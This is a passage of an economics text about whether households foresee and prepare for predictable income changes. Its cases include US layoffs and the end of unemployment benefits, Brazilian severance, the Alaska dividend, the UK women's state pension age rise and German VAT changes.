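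The journalist Amy Goldstein followed several of the families for her book *Janesville* (2017). Some workers used their right under the union contract to transfer to other General Motors plants. Some of these commuted to Fort Wayne, Indiana, for the working week while their families stayed in Wisconsin. Many others retrained at the local technical college. Goldstein found that laid-off workers who retrained later earned less and had steady work less often than those who had not. People who chose college may have had worse prospects to begin with, but a worker can take a warning seriously and still misjudge how to respond.

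The town also had some reason to doubt that the closure was final. General Motors kept the plant on standby, and state and local leaders campaigned for it to build a new small car there. A worker who put off selling a house in 2008 was betting that this campaign would succeed. The company chose a plant in Michigan in 2009, but it did not officially close the Janesville plant until 2015.

### How much a notified worker should save

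Under the theory of consumption smoothing, workers who receive a layoff notice often need to save much less than might be expected. For example, a household that takes home 4,000 a month might get two months' notice, spend six months on benefits that replace half its income, and then find a job at the old pay. It would lose 12,000 in total.

If the household has plenty of savings, it can spread that loss over the next ten years by spending 100 a month less. It would save only 200 during the notice period and cover most of the gap from its existing savings. If it has no savings and cannot borrow, it has to live on the 20,000 it will receive over the eight months. Spreading that money evenly would give it 2,500 a month, so it would have to cut its spending by more than a third on the day the letter came and save 3,000 before the job ended.

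In theory, the households with the least to fall back on should therefore respond most. More notice would make the task easier. With six months' notice instead of two, the household without savings could spend 3,000 a month throughout, a cut of a quarter.

A lasting fall in pay matters more than a few months out of work. If the new job pays 10 percent less for the rest of the ten years, even the household with savings should cut its spending by about 12 percent at once. American workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs often face lasting losses. *Anticipating Unemployment* (Gallen 2013) summarises estimates by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, who put the average discounted loss over 20 years at about $112,000 for people who lose their jobs in a recession and about $65,000 for those who do so in an expansion.

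### Saving in Denmark and Norway

Gallen studied Denmark, where tax records include bank balances as well as income. The paper, a draft marked "Preliminary and Incomplete", covers about 1,600 firms that had mass layoffs. In the year before the layoffs, workers who were about to lose their jobs added about $450 more to their bank accounts than co-workers who stayed.

The evidence for the $450 gap is weak. When Gallen compared workers only with others in the same firm, the gap shrank to about $380, and chance alone could have produced it. Gallen also counted everyone who had left the firm by the following year as laid off. Some of them may have been planning to quit, which is itself a reason to save.

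If the figure is right, though, it roughly matches what the theory predicts. Danish workers lost more than $20,000 in earnings over the five years after a layoff, but benefits and lower taxes cut the loss in their disposable income to about $4,800. A household that spread this loss over six years, starting the year before the layoff, would save $800 in that first year, or about $190 if it spread the loss over 25 years.

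The timing of the saving suggests that workers acted on their own suspicions. Danish firms had to give 30 days' notice of most mass layoffs, or eight weeks' notice if a firm with more than 100 employees was cutting over half its staff. Such short notice could explain only a little of the saving in the year before a layoff. Gallen reports signs of extra saving two years ahead, although that estimate is very imprecise.

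Basten, Fagereng and Telle (2016), in *Saving and Portfolio Allocation Before and After Job Loss*, followed Norwegian households for nine years around a job loss. In the years before it, the households saved more and moved money into safer assets. Afterwards they lost about $12,500 in after-tax pay and drew about $3,000 from their financial savings, which covered roughly a quarter of the loss.

### Does expecting a layoff soften the blow?

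If people prepare for layoffs they see coming, they should cut their spending less when laid off than people who are surprised. Stephens (2003) tested this in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, using the same American survey of older workers that Hendren later used. Job loss reduced household spending significantly, but he found little evidence that households that had expected it cut their spending any less.

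*Consumption effects of job loss expectations* (Dias da Silva, Rusinova and Weißler, 2023) used a European Central Bank survey of workers in six euro-area countries between 2020 and 2023. Workers who lost their jobs unexpectedly cut their spending, while those who had thought the loss likely cut it much less. Workers who had feared a layoff but kept their jobs did not raise their spending afterwards, although they should have under the simplest version of the theory.

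One possible reason for the disagreement is that the American answers predict job loss poorly. Workers who put their chance of losing their job at 60 percent were still very likely to keep it, so a layoff came as a shock to them too. Stephens would then have been comparing people who were all more or less surprised. The European survey asks about the next three months, and many European workers who are about to lose a job may already have a layoff letter by then. Dias da Silva and colleagues also could not fully separate layoffs from resignations, and people who plan to resign can easily plan their spending. They checked their results on workers who went on to look for a job, who are less likely to have left by choice.

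### Why so little saving?

Notified workers look for jobs, and the saving that researchers have found before layoffs is small. But none of these studies measured saving between receiving notice and the last day at work. The Swedish workers with long notice would make the best test, but Cederlöf and colleagues followed only their job search, employment and pay.

Disbelief explains much of workers' inaction before the layoff letter arrives. The workers in Du and colleagues' surveys barely reacted to rising risk, and Swedish workers searched much harder once they knew they were on the layoff list. Disbelief explains less after the letter, because workers who start looking for another job have evidently believed the news, though some may still be too hopeful about how quickly they will find one or how well it will pay.

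Insurance is the best explanation for Denmark, where unemployment benefits replace up to 90 percent of earlier pay, capped at about $700 a week, and about 90 percent of workers have signed up for them. Insurance explains less in the United States, where ordinary benefits replace about 30 to 40 percent of earlier pay and households have to rely more on a spouse finding work or on spending less on groceries. American households may still expect more help from benefits than they will get, and their spending around the date those benefits run out is a separate test of foresight.

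The length of notice limits how much a worker can save before the job ends. Under the American rule of two months' notice, a worker who managed to put aside a fifth of each pay packet would have saved less than half a month's pay by the last day. Longer notice would help only if the household can spare something each month.

Many workers who are about to lose their jobs have little savings to draw on. Half of the Danish workers in this position had less than $3,000, or about five weeks of typical disposable income. Andersen, Jensen and colleagues (2023) found in *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?* that Danish households together covered about half of their lost income over two years from bank accounts and other ready money, and another 30 percent by spending less. Dias da Silva and colleagues found that workers with little in the bank cut their spending more after losing a job than wealthier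 workers did.

Such households might buy extra insurance against job loss, but hardly any company sells it. Hendren argues that this is because workers know too much about their own risk of being laid off. Those who suspect a layoff would be the first to buy, so premiums would have to be high enough to cover their claims. Hendren estimates that insurers would need to charge at least 70 percent more than the fair price, and more likely over 300 percent more, while workers would pay only about 60 percent more. One company, PayCheck Guardian, started selling such policies in 2008 and stopped in 2009.

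## The predictable end of unemployment benefits

In most American states, unemployment benefits normally stop after six months. A worker who is still out of a job can foresee a large fall in income, and economists can watch what the household does as the date approaches. Ganong and Noel (2019) did this with bank records in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*. Household income, including a partner's wages and other income, was 83 percent of its level before the job loss while the benefits lasted and 54 percent after they ended, a fall of about 35 percent.

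The worker may find a job before benefits run out, but this becomes unlikely as the months pass. Microeconomic Insights' *Consumer spending during unemployment*, a plain-language account of the research, puts the chance that benefits will run out first at about 75 percent for someone who has been out of work for five months.

The end of unemployment benefits is easier to interpret than other predictable changes in income. Retired people have more time to cook and look for bargains, so they can spend less and live just as well, whereas the unemployed have no more free time in the month after their benefits end than in the month before. A household that spends a tax rebate only when it arrives may be shortsighted, or it may have been unable to borrow. But a household that expects its income to fall needs only somewhere to save to keep its spending steady. Everyone in Ganong and Noel's data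 had a bank account, because the states paid the benefits into one.

### Spending month by month

Ganong and Noel followed 182,000 households that banked with JPMorgan Chase in 20 states and received benefits between January 2014 and June 2016. They focused on spending on things that people use up quickly, such as food and fuel, because a household that stops buying furniture can still use what it has. This spending fell by 6 percent when unemployment began, then by less than 1 percent a month while the benefits lasted. When the benefits ended, it fell by 12 percent, more than in all the earlier months of unemployment combined.

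The 6 percent fall in spending at job loss is weak evidence about foresight, because most job losses come as a surprise. The 12 percent fall came when benefits ended, on a date households had known for months. They cut spending by 16 percent on groceries, 15 percent at drugstores and 14 percent on medical bills. Spending stayed low for at least five months, so they were not just using up stored food. Some may have eaten better than these figures suggest, since bank records do not capture free food.

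In Florida, where benefits lasted only four months at the time, spending dropped after four months and was stable after six. This suggests that spending drops because benefits end, rather than because of something else that happens after six months without work, such as employers losing interest in the applicant. In New Jersey, many workers received their last pay cheque and their first benefit payment in the same week. Average income rose by 10 percent for a month, and spending rose with it, although these households knew that their income was about to fall.

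### Which kind of household spends like this?

Ganong and Noel compared the bank records with several models of household spending. A permanent-income household smooths its spending over its whole life and can borrow freely to do so. A buffer-stock household can borrow only up to a limit, so it keeps some savings in case of bad luck. An inattentive household knows that its benefits will end but underestimates how much income it will lose.

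| Household in the model | Spending while benefits last | Spending when benefits end | Match with the bank records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent income | Almost level | Hardly changes | Misses the fall |
| Buffer stock | Falls gradually | No unusual fall | Misses the fall |
| Hand-to-mouth | Follows income | Falls by all the lost income | Fall much too large |
| Inattentive | Falls too fast | Falls somewhat | Fall too small |
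| One quarter present-biased, the rest buffer-stock | Falls slightly | Falls sharply | Close |

The buffer-stock model fits observed spending poorly because its households prepare for the end of benefits. Each month without a job makes it more likely that benefits will run out, so these households gradually cut their spending and have mostly adjusted before the benefits end.

A borrowing limit cannot explain the fall in spending when benefits end on its own, because it does not stop anyone from saving. Ganong and Noel modelled the extreme case of a household with no savings and no credit. Even this household would gradually cut its spending before the benefits end, because it will need the money more later.

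Present bias can explain the failure to save. In the model, a household in month t chooses its spending c to maximise

u(cₜ) + β[δu(cₜ₊₁) + δ²u(cₜ₊₂) + …]

In this formula, u is the satisfaction the household gets from spending, and δ is its ordinary patience, about 0.99 a month. The extra factor β reduces the weight of every later month. With β at 0.5, the household values next month about half as much as this month, but it values the two months after that almost equally. It therefore keeps putting off saving, and if it has nothing in the bank, it lives hand to mouth.

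If every household behaved this way, average spending would fall much more than it did. Ganong and Noel's model matched the data best when about 25 percent of households had a β of about 0.5 and the rest had almost no present bias. Present-biased people also put off looking for work, so they make up about a third of those still unemployed when the benefits end. If a third of households cut their spending by 35 percent, the average falls by about 12 percent.

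Ordinary impatience could produce a similar path, but only if some households valued satisfaction a year away about one five-hundredth as much as satisfaction today. Ganong and Noel had not used Florida to choose the parameters of the mix with present bias, but the mix also fit better there, with an error score of 169 compared with 406 for the buffer-stock model.

In the abstract of a 2017 draft, *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, Ganong and Noel wrote that a model with inattentive consumers could match the fall in spending when benefits end, but in the published version the predicted fall is too small. They had already raised another objection to the inattention explanation in a 2016 set of slides, *How Does Unemployment Insurance Affect Consumer Spending?* If people save their attention for what matters most, households with little money should prepare best, but their spending fell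 the most.

The evidence for a distinct group of hand-to-mouth households is weaker than the evidence against full foresight. A large share of slightly shortsighted households could produce a similar average. Ganong and Noel could not tell which explanation was true because individual households' income and spending vary too much from month to month.

### Brazilian workers with months of pay in hand

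Many of the American households had little to save from, and the typical one had only about $1,250 in its current account. Laid-off workers in Brazil often receive a large lump sum, made up of severance pay and the balance of a savings account that their employer paid into and they usually could not touch while they had the job. Gerard and Naritomi, in *Job Displacement Insurance and (the Lack of) Consumption-Smoothing*, studied workers in the state of São Paulo who were due an average of 4.7 months' wages this way. Most could also claim up to five monthly unemployment payments.

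São Paulo rewards shoppers for giving their identity number at purchase, which creates a record of what they buy. Gerard and Naritomi matched these records to job histories and compared workers in almost 78,000 layoffs with workers who kept their jobs. Laid-off workers raised their spending by about 35 percent, but a year later they were spending 14 percent less than before the layoff. Workers fired for misconduct, who received no severance pay or unemployment benefits, cut their spending by as much as 26 percent.

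Some of the extra spending may have been reasonable. A worker who had waited years for access to a locked account might sensibly replace a broken fridge. But spending on food also rose by around 17 percent. The records cover only about a quarter of households' purchases of goods and leave out rent and services, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of total spending.

Spending was also flat in the months before the unemployment payments ended and then fell by 8 to 13 percent. Gerard and Naritomi point out that these workers could have kept their consumption steady well beyond that date by spending the lump sum more slowly. A shortage of money is a much less convincing explanation here than in the United States.

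In a small survey by Gerard and Naritomi, most claimants said they would not want all their unemployment payments at once, even though it would leave them better off financially. Many explained that they needed to control their spending. Workers who know this about themselves may save even less, because they expect to spend anything they put aside before the benefits end. Gerard and Naritomi could match the data with a strong present bias (a β of 0.44) if workers did not foresee their own weakness, but a milder one (0.70) was enough if they did. People can therefore have accurate expectations, even about themselves, and still fail to prepare.

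The Brazilian data are also evidence against Ganong and Noel's mix of households, in which a minority are present-biased. If that minority took longer to find work, spending should have jumped most among the workers who were unemployed longest. But it jumped by similar amounts whether workers found a job immediately or were still looking a year later.

### Hoping to find a job first

Households might still be behaving sensibly if they have a good chance of finding work before the benefits end. Suppose a household has one month of benefits left, no savings and no credit. Its income is 83 this month. Next month, it has a 75 percent chance of getting 54 and a 25 percent chance of getting 100 because the worker has found a job. Suppose also that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to it when its spending is half as high. If it plans only for these two months, it should save the amount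 s that makes a dollar worth as much now as on average next month:

1/(83 − s)² = 0.75/(54 + s)² + 0.25/(100 + s)²

The household should save about 11 this month, while the benefits are still coming in. That means cutting its spending by 14 percent, to about 72, and spending 65 next month if it hasn't found a job. It would save 14.5 if it were certain to stay unemployed, so the hope of a job reduces its saving only a little. It should save more than 11 if it might be out of work for longer. In the bank records, spending was falling by less than 1 percent a month at this stage.

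Ganong and Noel calculated how optimistic people would have to be about finding work for the actual path of spending to make sense. They would need to believe they had a 62 percent chance of finding a job in the month their benefits ended. The real chance was about 26 percent, up from 19 percent the month before. A model with such beliefs fitted the data better than any other in the 2016 slides, so the case against it depends on how implausible the beliefs are.

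Jobseekers tend to be too optimistic. In a survey by the economist Johannes Spinnewijn, they expected to find work in 7 weeks on average but took 23. When Ganong and Noel put this degree of optimism into their model, households saved too little early on and had to make bigger cuts later, but their spending still did not drop suddenly when the benefits ended. Optimism may therefore explain why people save so little, but not the timing of their spending cuts.

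### When small mistakes cost little

Planning takes effort, and a household may reasonably skip it if doing so would cost only a few dollars. Kueng (2018), in *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers*, found evidence for this in Alaska, where a state investment fund pays residents a dividend every October. The dividend averages about $1,700 a person, and newspapers forecast the amount well in advance. Under the simplest theory, a household with savings would spread the money over the year instead of spending more in October.

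Kueng compared users of a personal finance website in Alaska with users in the state of Washington. The Alaskans spent about 25 percent of the Alaska Permanent Fund dividend on everyday goods and services within three months of receiving it, and did not raise their spending beforehand. High-income households spent more than half of it, while lower-income households with savings spent less than a tenth. Chang-Tai Hsieh had earlier found that Alaskans barely responded to the payment, but *Revisiting the Response of Household Spending to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Kueng, 2015) attributes that result largely to errors in survey respondents' reported incomes.

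High-income households have the least reason to worry about the timing, because the dividend is such a small part of their budget. Kueng (2015), in *Explaining Consumption Excess Sensitivity with Near-Rationality*, derives an approximate rule for the cost of uneven spending:

loss ≈ (γ/2) × the average of (percentage gap from even spending)²

Here γ measures how much a household dislikes uneven spending. If γ is 2 and spending swings between 10 percent too high and 10 percent too low, the household is as badly off as if its total spending were about 1 percent lower. If the swings are 1 percent, the loss is only 0.01 percent. The Alaskan households would have lost between 0.1 and 4.2 percent if they had spent the whole dividend on arrival. They actually lost less than 0.1 percent.

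The same calculation gives a much larger loss for the unemployed. Suppose a household that used to take home 100 a month lives hand to mouth on 83 a month for six months of benefits, then on 54 a month for three months before the worker finds a job. Spread evenly, the same total would have allowed it to spend 73 a month. Its loss is about 3.5 percent of its spending over the nine months by the rule, and 4 percent by an exact calculation. If the household used to take home $4,000 a month, that is a loss of about $1,000.

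Few people would knowingly give up $1,000 to avoid making a budget. In *Quick-Fixing*, Andre, Flynn and colleagues (2024) asked about 5,000 American households how they would respond to unexpected gains and losses of $50 to $10,000. Almost 70 percent followed simple rules for small amounts, such as spending or saving all of a gain, but tended to drop them for large ones. In a model built on the answers, the rules cost households an average of only $17 a quarter. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people tolerate small mistakes and think harder about large ones.

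According to Ganong and Noel, households that relied more on unemployment benefits cut their spending by slightly more for each dollar they lost, so the unemployed did not plan more carefully when more was at stake. The argument that people fail to prepare for predictable income changes because the failure does them little harm therefore explains the behaviour of prosperous Alaskans well, but it is a poor explanation for people whose benefits are about to end.

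Kueng's lower-income households with savings are good evidence for foresight, since they had more to lose and spread the dividend over time. But they also had practice, because the dividend comes every year, while many workers may run out of unemployment benefits only once. Lower-income Alaskans with little saved spent about a quarter of the dividend soon after it arrived, so practice was not enough without some savings.

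## Britain's rise in the women's state pension age

British women born in the 1950s had much longer to prepare for a gap in their income than Americans have before their unemployment benefits run out. Since the 1940s, women had been able to claim the state pension at 60 and men at 65. The government announced in 1993 that it would raise the women's age to 65, and the Pensions Act 1995 scheduled the rise over ten years from April 2010.

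Women born before 6 April 1950 would still get their pension at 60, and those born on or after 6 April 1955 would get it at 65. About 1.8 million women born in between would get theirs between 60 and 65, depending on their date of birth. The first women to lose any pension had 15 years' notice. Parliament sped up the rise in the Pensions Act 2011, giving some women only about five years' notice of the change. The women's age reached 65 in November 2018, and the age for both sexes reached 66 in October 2020.

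*Why does raising the early retirement age affect employment?* (Coile, Cribb and colleagues, 2025) puts the full basic pension at up to £6,500 a year in 2020–21 prices, so five lost years come to about £32,500. A woman who turned 40 in 1995 could have replaced that by saving about £31 a week until she turned 60, even without interest. She could also have planned to work until 65. With perfect foresight, she would have started weighing these options in 1995.

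### What women knew

The government surveyed people about the change several times before it took effect. The table combines results from Murphy's *Public awareness of State Pension age equalisation* (2004), a government research report, and *Women's State Pension age*, by the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about public bodies.

| Survey | Knew the women's age would rise | Knew their own pension age |
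|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 27% of women aged 18–55 | 35% of women aged 18–55 |
| 2003–04 | 73% of people aged 45–54 | 43% of women facing a later pension |
| 2006 | 90% of women aged 45–54 | No question on this |
| 2007 | 85% of women aged 48–59 | Half of those with an age between 60 and 65 thought it was 60 |

The 43 percent comes from a lenient test that counted any answer above 60 and up to 65 as correct. The UK Government, in *Government's new decision* (2026), points out that the figure includes women as young as 16. But Murphy found that, among the women facing a later pension, age was not an important predictor of who knew. Having a job and a private pension mattered more. Of the women with a private pension, 47 percent passed the test, compared with 38 percent of those without one.

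Among men and women together, 69 percent of people with a degree had heard that the women's state pension age would rise, compared with 53 percent of those with no qualifications. People who expected to live mainly on the basic state pension had more at stake than people who expected to live on an employer's pension, but they were less likely to have heard.

Some women had the right expectation by accident. A fifth of the women in Murphy's survey thought the women's pension age was already 65. A 25-year-old who believed this would plan for the right age without having heard of the reform.

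Most women who were wrong about their state pension age in 2007 probably thought it was lower than it was. Among women whose pension age had risen to 65, 36 percent still thought it was 60. If all the others were right, the average woman in this group expected her pension 1.8 years too early. Under rational expectations, such errors should cancel out. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the state pension, now doubts that the 2007 survey was representative, but the Ombudsman found no sign that officials doubted it at the time.

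Most of these women had heard that the age was rising, which is the first of the four steps from news to action. Many had not worked out what the change meant for them. In December 2007, officials wrote to ministers that some women "do not understand how this relates specifically to them".

### When the letters came

For years the department relied on leaflets, advertising and, from about 2001, an online calculator. In a 1999 newspaper advert, it explained that women born after 6 April 1955 would have to wait until 65 for their pension, but did not mention women born in the five years before that. Of the people in Murphy's survey who knew about the change, 47 percent had heard about it on television and only 2 percent from the department.

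In November 2006, officials proposed writing to the women concerned. The first letters went out in April 2009, a year before the age began to rise. The department stopped sending them in March 2011 because the government was planning a faster rise. It wrote to a further group between January 2012 and November 2013.

One woman who complained to the Ombudsman turned 60 in April 2015 and received her letter in October 2012. By then her pension age had risen by six years. To replace those six years of pension before she turned 60, she would have had to save about £300 a week.

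The Ombudsman concluded in 2021 that the department had provided adequate information until 2004 but then responded poorly to its own research, and that it should have started sending the letters 28 months earlier. In the final report in 2024, the Ombudsman found that the women in six sample cases had lost chances to make informed decisions but had suffered no direct financial loss. The Ombudsman would have recommended paying each of them between £1,000 and £2,950.

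The government refused to pay compensation in December 2024. It reconsidered after a 2007 research report came to light in a court case, then refused again in January 2026, while apologising for the delay. When an MP asked about compensation that October, a minister referred her to the existing decision, according to UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026).

One of the UK Government's reasons was that many women would not have read an earlier letter. Between 2004 and 2006, the department sent millions of unrequested pension forecasts. Only 59 percent of women in their 50s and 30 percent of people in their 40s read any part of them. Among people who rated their knowledge of pensions as good, 46 percent read the forecast and leaflet, compared with 16 percent of those who knew little or nothing.

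The forecasts are an imperfect guide because they gave the amount of the pension but not the date it would start. A letter headed "Important information about your State Pension age" might have worked better. But reportedly only about a third of the people who received such letters in 2012 remembered them. Writing to everyone would still have left many women uninformed, especially those who knew least to begin with.

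The government also argued that women who knew the age was rising could reasonably have been expected to look up their own pension age. That may be a fair principle for deciding on compensation, but many women in the 2007 survey evidently had not done so.

### Working longer and living on less

The pension age rose in steps, so Coile and colleagues could compare women born only a few months apart, some of whom had reached their pension age while others had not. They used about 346,000 survey responses from women aged 59 to 67 between 2009 and 2021. Having to wait for the pension raised the share of women in paid work by 9.3 percentage points, and almost all the increase came from women staying in their jobs longer. Among women who were working at 59, the rise was about 15 points.

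Women with little money responded most. Coile and colleagues divided women into quarters by their financial wealth in their mid-50s, excluding homes and pensions. Employment rose by 24 percentage points in the poorest quarter and by 11 in the richest. This points to a liquidity constraint, since a woman with no savings could not retire at 60 and wait for her pension. Cribb, Emmerson and Tetlow's *Signals matter?* (2016), which studied the first part of the rise, did not find that a lack of credit played a role. Coile and colleagues' study is better evidence on this point because it covers the whole rise and compares women by their actual wealth.

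Extra earnings made up for only part of the lost pension. Cribb and Emmerson find in *Can't wait to get my pension* that, as the age rose from 60 to 63, the household incomes of the women affected fell by an average of £32 a week and their income poverty rate rose by 6.4 percentage points.

Women who had already stopped working did worst. Cribb, Henry and Karjalainen (2025), in *The effect of increasing the female state pension age*, found that women who were out of work at 58 did not go back to work when the pension age rose. Waiting for the pension left them £81 a week worse off, when their own incomes averaged only £147 a week at 59. Many could not easily have returned to work, since 46 percent had a limiting health condition. While they waited, their life satisfaction was 0.38 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10.

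Yet these women did not spend more on food, clothes, fuel and similar items once their pensions began, and the estimate rules out a rise of more than about £7 a week. A hand-to-mouth household would have raised its spending as soon as the £81 arrived, just as Ganong and Noel's unemployed households cut theirs when their benefits ended.

Cribb and colleagues suggest that the women may have adjusted their spending earlier, when they learned about the change. But the survey covers only about 37 percent of household spending, mostly on essentials, and leaves out holidays, transport and furniture. Women were more likely to visit museums and theatres once they had their pensions, so they had probably been going without some things before then. About three-quarters of those out of work had partners, whose incomes may have covered much of the gap.

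### Signs of earlier preparation

These comparisons would miss much of the preparation that perfect foresight implies. If a woman took on more hours at 52 because her pension would start late, she would have done so well before the ages the researchers compared. Coile and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats any lasting change in work before 60 as part of the general differences between birth years.

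Their data offer a clue about saving. Women whose pension age ended up at 65 or more lost an average of £39,600 in basic pension, compared with about £3,100 for those whose age ended up between 60 and 61. If the later-born women had saved enough to cover much of that loss, they should have been noticeably richer in their mid-50s. But the distribution of financial wealth was very similar for earlier-born and later-born women, and their average private pension wealth differed little.

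This is only weak evidence that women did not save ahead. The later-born women learned of part of their loss only in 2011, and they reached their mid-50s around the time of the financial crisis, which may have wiped out some extra savings.

Retirement plans also seem to have been slow to change. In 2002, seven years after the Act, 70 percent of women whose pension age had risen to 65 expected to retire before that age, and 40 percent expected to retire at 60. Some may have had private pensions or partners to rely on.

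Coile and colleagues cite work by Artmann and others, who found that women in Germany responded years ahead, changing how much they worked in their 50s when their future pension wealth changed. Some British women may well have done the same, even though the British studies could not detect it.

### Is working longer the rational response?

A defender of rational expectations could say that the women who stayed in work acted rationally. A woman who knew in 1995 that her pension would start at 65 could have planned to work until then and saved nothing extra. At 61, she would still be working, as would a woman who had found out at 58 and could not afford to stop, so the rise in employment is poor evidence on whether women saw the change coming.

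The size of the response is more informative. In theory, women who lose more pension should work longer, but Coile and colleagues found no such pattern. Employment rose by 16 percentage points among women who lost about £3,100 and by 12 percentage points among those who lost £39,600. This result would be consistent with foresight if women facing large losses had done more of their extra work in their 50s.

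The behaviour of the richest quarter of women is also hard to explain by foresight alone. Many could have retired at 60 and lived on savings until the pension started. British pensioners can keep their whole pension while they work, and employers generally cannot dismiss people for reaching pension age. In the Netherlands, many jobs end automatically at that age, so a later pension age can keep people in work without any decision by them. Coile and colleagues suggest that some British women treat the official age as the normal time to retire. These women would work longer when the age rose, even if they had not forecast anything.

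*Costly attention and retirement* (Hentall-MacCuish, 2026) used survey data on people's beliefs about their pension age to help explain why more women stop work on reaching that age than their finances would predict. In its model, learning about pension policy takes effort, so households sensibly remain partly ignorant. A woman who is unsure when her pension will start has a reason to keep working until it does. When the model had to match the survey data, mistaken beliefs explained 51 percent of the excess fall in employment at pension age.

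Ignorance can be rational in this sense, but finding out would have to take a lot of effort to justify it here. Checking a date of birth against a table takes a few minutes, and a mistake could leave a woman thousands of pounds short. More likely, many women did not suspect there was anything to check.

Modelling the reform as a shock anticipated from 1995 would therefore date the news far too early for many women. For a woman who first learned of it from a letter in 2012, the reform was closer to a surprise, even though the law was 17 years old. According to the 2025 version of the paper, by Hentall-MacCuish, the effort of learning about pension policy makes a higher pension age up to 15 percent less effective at keeping older people in work, and information letters would raise employment and welfare.

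## Tax changes announced before they take effect

Governments usually announce the size and date of a tax change months or years ahead. Many British women were unaware of a change in their pension age despite long notice. But when Germany announced a rise in value-added tax, people of every age and level of education responded.

Germany's budget deficit exceeded the European Union's limit of 3 percent of GDP every year from 2001 to 2004. The EU threatened a fine in November 2005. A few days later, the new coalition government announced that it would raise VAT from 16 to 19 percent in January 2007. The price of a washing machine that cost 1,000 euros before tax would rise 2.6 percent, from 1,160 to 1,190 euros. Food, books and some other goods kept their lower rate.

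### When it pays to buy early

A coming price rise matters most for goods that last for years. Suppose a share d of the good wears out each year, prices will rise by π over the next year, and savings earn interest at a rate i. For each euro the household spends on the good, the cost of owning it for a year is

1 − (1 − d)(1 + π)/(1 + i)

Suppose a 1,000-euro fridge loses 20 percent of its value in a year, the interest rate is 3 percent and prices are steady. The fridge will be worth 800 euros in a year, which is equivalent to 777 euros today, so owning it for the year costs 223 euros. If fridge prices are about to rise by 2.6 percent, the used fridge will be worth about 821 euros and the cost of owning it falls to 203 euros. A household whose demand rises in proportion to this fall in cost would want about 10 percent more durable goods. Because it normally replaces only a fifth of them each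 year, its purchases that year would be about 50 percent higher than usual. It cannot store services such as haircuts, so it would shift only 2 or 3 percent of its spending on them.

Buying the washing machine before the tax rise saves the household 30 euros, but the 1,160 euros it spends would have earned about 2.90 euros a month in interest. If it buys more than about ten months early, it loses more in interest than it saves. A household with perfect foresight would therefore have brought few purchases forward to November 2005 and many to late 2006.

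### German households and similar households abroad

Germans might have become keener to shop in 2006 for other reasons, such as a stronger economy. To allow for this, D'Acunto, Hoang and Weber (2021), in *Managing Households' Expectations with Unconventional Policies*, compared them with people in France, Sweden and Britain, using a monthly survey of about 2,000 Germans and its counterparts abroad. Respondents say whether it is a good time to buy large items such as furniture, and whether they expect prices to rise faster over the next twelve months than over the last twelve.

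D'Acunto and colleagues paired each German with a foreigner who answered in the same month and was similar in sex, age, education, income and social status. The survey questions different people each month, so they also paired people from before the announcement with similar people from after it. They then measured the effect as

(Germans after − Germans before) − (foreigners after − foreigners before)

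The French are the best comparison because they had the same interest rates as the Germans, and the European Central Bank did not raise rates to offset the German tax. Before the announcement, the answers in Germany and abroad had moved in parallel.

After the announcement, the share of Germans who expected inflation to rise quadrupled. It stayed high until the tax went up, then fell back. Expectations started to climb substantially in January 2006, the first month in which a twelve-month forecast would cover the tax rise. Inflation did not increase until 2007, so people were not simply projecting price rises they had already seen.

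Germans' readiness to buy durable goods rose by 3.8 percentage points in December 2005, compared with similar foreigners. The gap widened through 2006, reached 34 points in November and disappeared in January 2007. Households with foresight would behave very similarly. The early rise in expected inflation shows that many people knew about the tax a year ahead. The final rush alone would not show this, because people who noticed the tax only in the autumn would have joined it too.

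The survey records what people thought of buying, not what each person bought. But the average answer closely follows actual spending on durable goods, and D'Acunto and colleagues roughly calculate that the announcement added about 10 percentage points to growth in that spending. *The Effect of Unconventional Fiscal Policy on Consumption Expenditure* (D'Acunto, Hoang and Weber, 2016), the early version of the research, found that spending on other goods also grew faster in 2006, so Germans were not just cutting other spending to pay for durables.

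### Who responded

The response was about the same for men and women, young and old, and people with the most and the least education. But readiness to buy rose less among people who could not save, had low incomes or rented their homes, although they expected about as much inflation as everyone else. They had heard, believed and understood the news, but a liquidity constraint probably stopped them from acting on it.

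Patience also seems to matter. Among people with above-average incomes, the link between expecting inflation and being ready to buy was about 40 percent stronger for regular savers than for people who did not save, a gap that lack of money does not explain well.

The survey also covers two announcements that should have worked in much the same way. In July 2013 and January 2014, the European Central Bank said it expected to keep interest rates low for an extended period. It hoped people would expect higher inflation and spend sooner. Financial markets and professional forecasters reacted, but German households, even those of graduates, changed neither their inflation expectations nor their readiness to buy. Households would have had to work out how low interest rates would affect prices, whereas the VAT announcement gave them the price rise directly. In *Managing Households' Expectations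 with Simple Economic Policies* (2019), D'Acunto, Hoang and Weber argue that policies aimed at households need to be simple to work.

### Germany's temporary tax cut in 2020

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Germany cut VAT from 19 to 16 percent for the second half of 2020. The government announced the cut only four weeks ahead but stressed from the start that the old rate would return in January.

*A Temporary VAT Cut as Unconventional Fiscal Policy* (Bachmann, Born and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey from July 2020. Almost all respondents knew about the cut, but only 58 percent also knew that it would end. Those who knew it would end were about 10 percentage points more likely to plan extra purchases of durable goods. Everyone faced the same lower prices, so the difference probably comes from knowing that prices would go back up.

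The survey gives little support to the alternative explanation that people learned the end date because they were already shopping for a fridge. Of those who planned to buy more for reasons unrelated to prices, 57 percent knew the end date, about the same as in the whole sample. Of those who gave the tax as a reason, 68 percent knew it.

In January 2021, Bachmann and colleagues asked about 10,000 people what they had spent. Households that thought shops had passed on the tax cut had spent about 37 percent more on durable goods than other households. Foresight explains only part of that difference, because a low price attracts shoppers whatever they expect later. Shoppers need very little foresight to use a sale with an end date, and people who said they always decide in the moment responded as strongly as people who plan ahead.

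Young and middle-aged households with little wealth responded most to the tax cut, whereas in 2006, before a tax rise, households with less money had responded least. A tax cut lets a household with little money afford a fridge sooner, while a coming tax rise gives it a reason to buy early but no help in paying.

### Waiting for a tax cut

If a government announces a future tax cut on wages, people have a reason to put off work. In June 2001, President George W. Bush signed a law that cut American income tax rates in steps, with some of the largest cuts due in 2004 and 2006. *Phased-In Tax Cuts and Economic Activity* (House and Shapiro, 2006) estimates that the average tax on an extra dollar of wages was 35.9 cents in late 2001 and 34.4 cents from 2006. A worker would therefore keep 2.4 percent more of the same pay by earning it in 2006 instead of late 2001.

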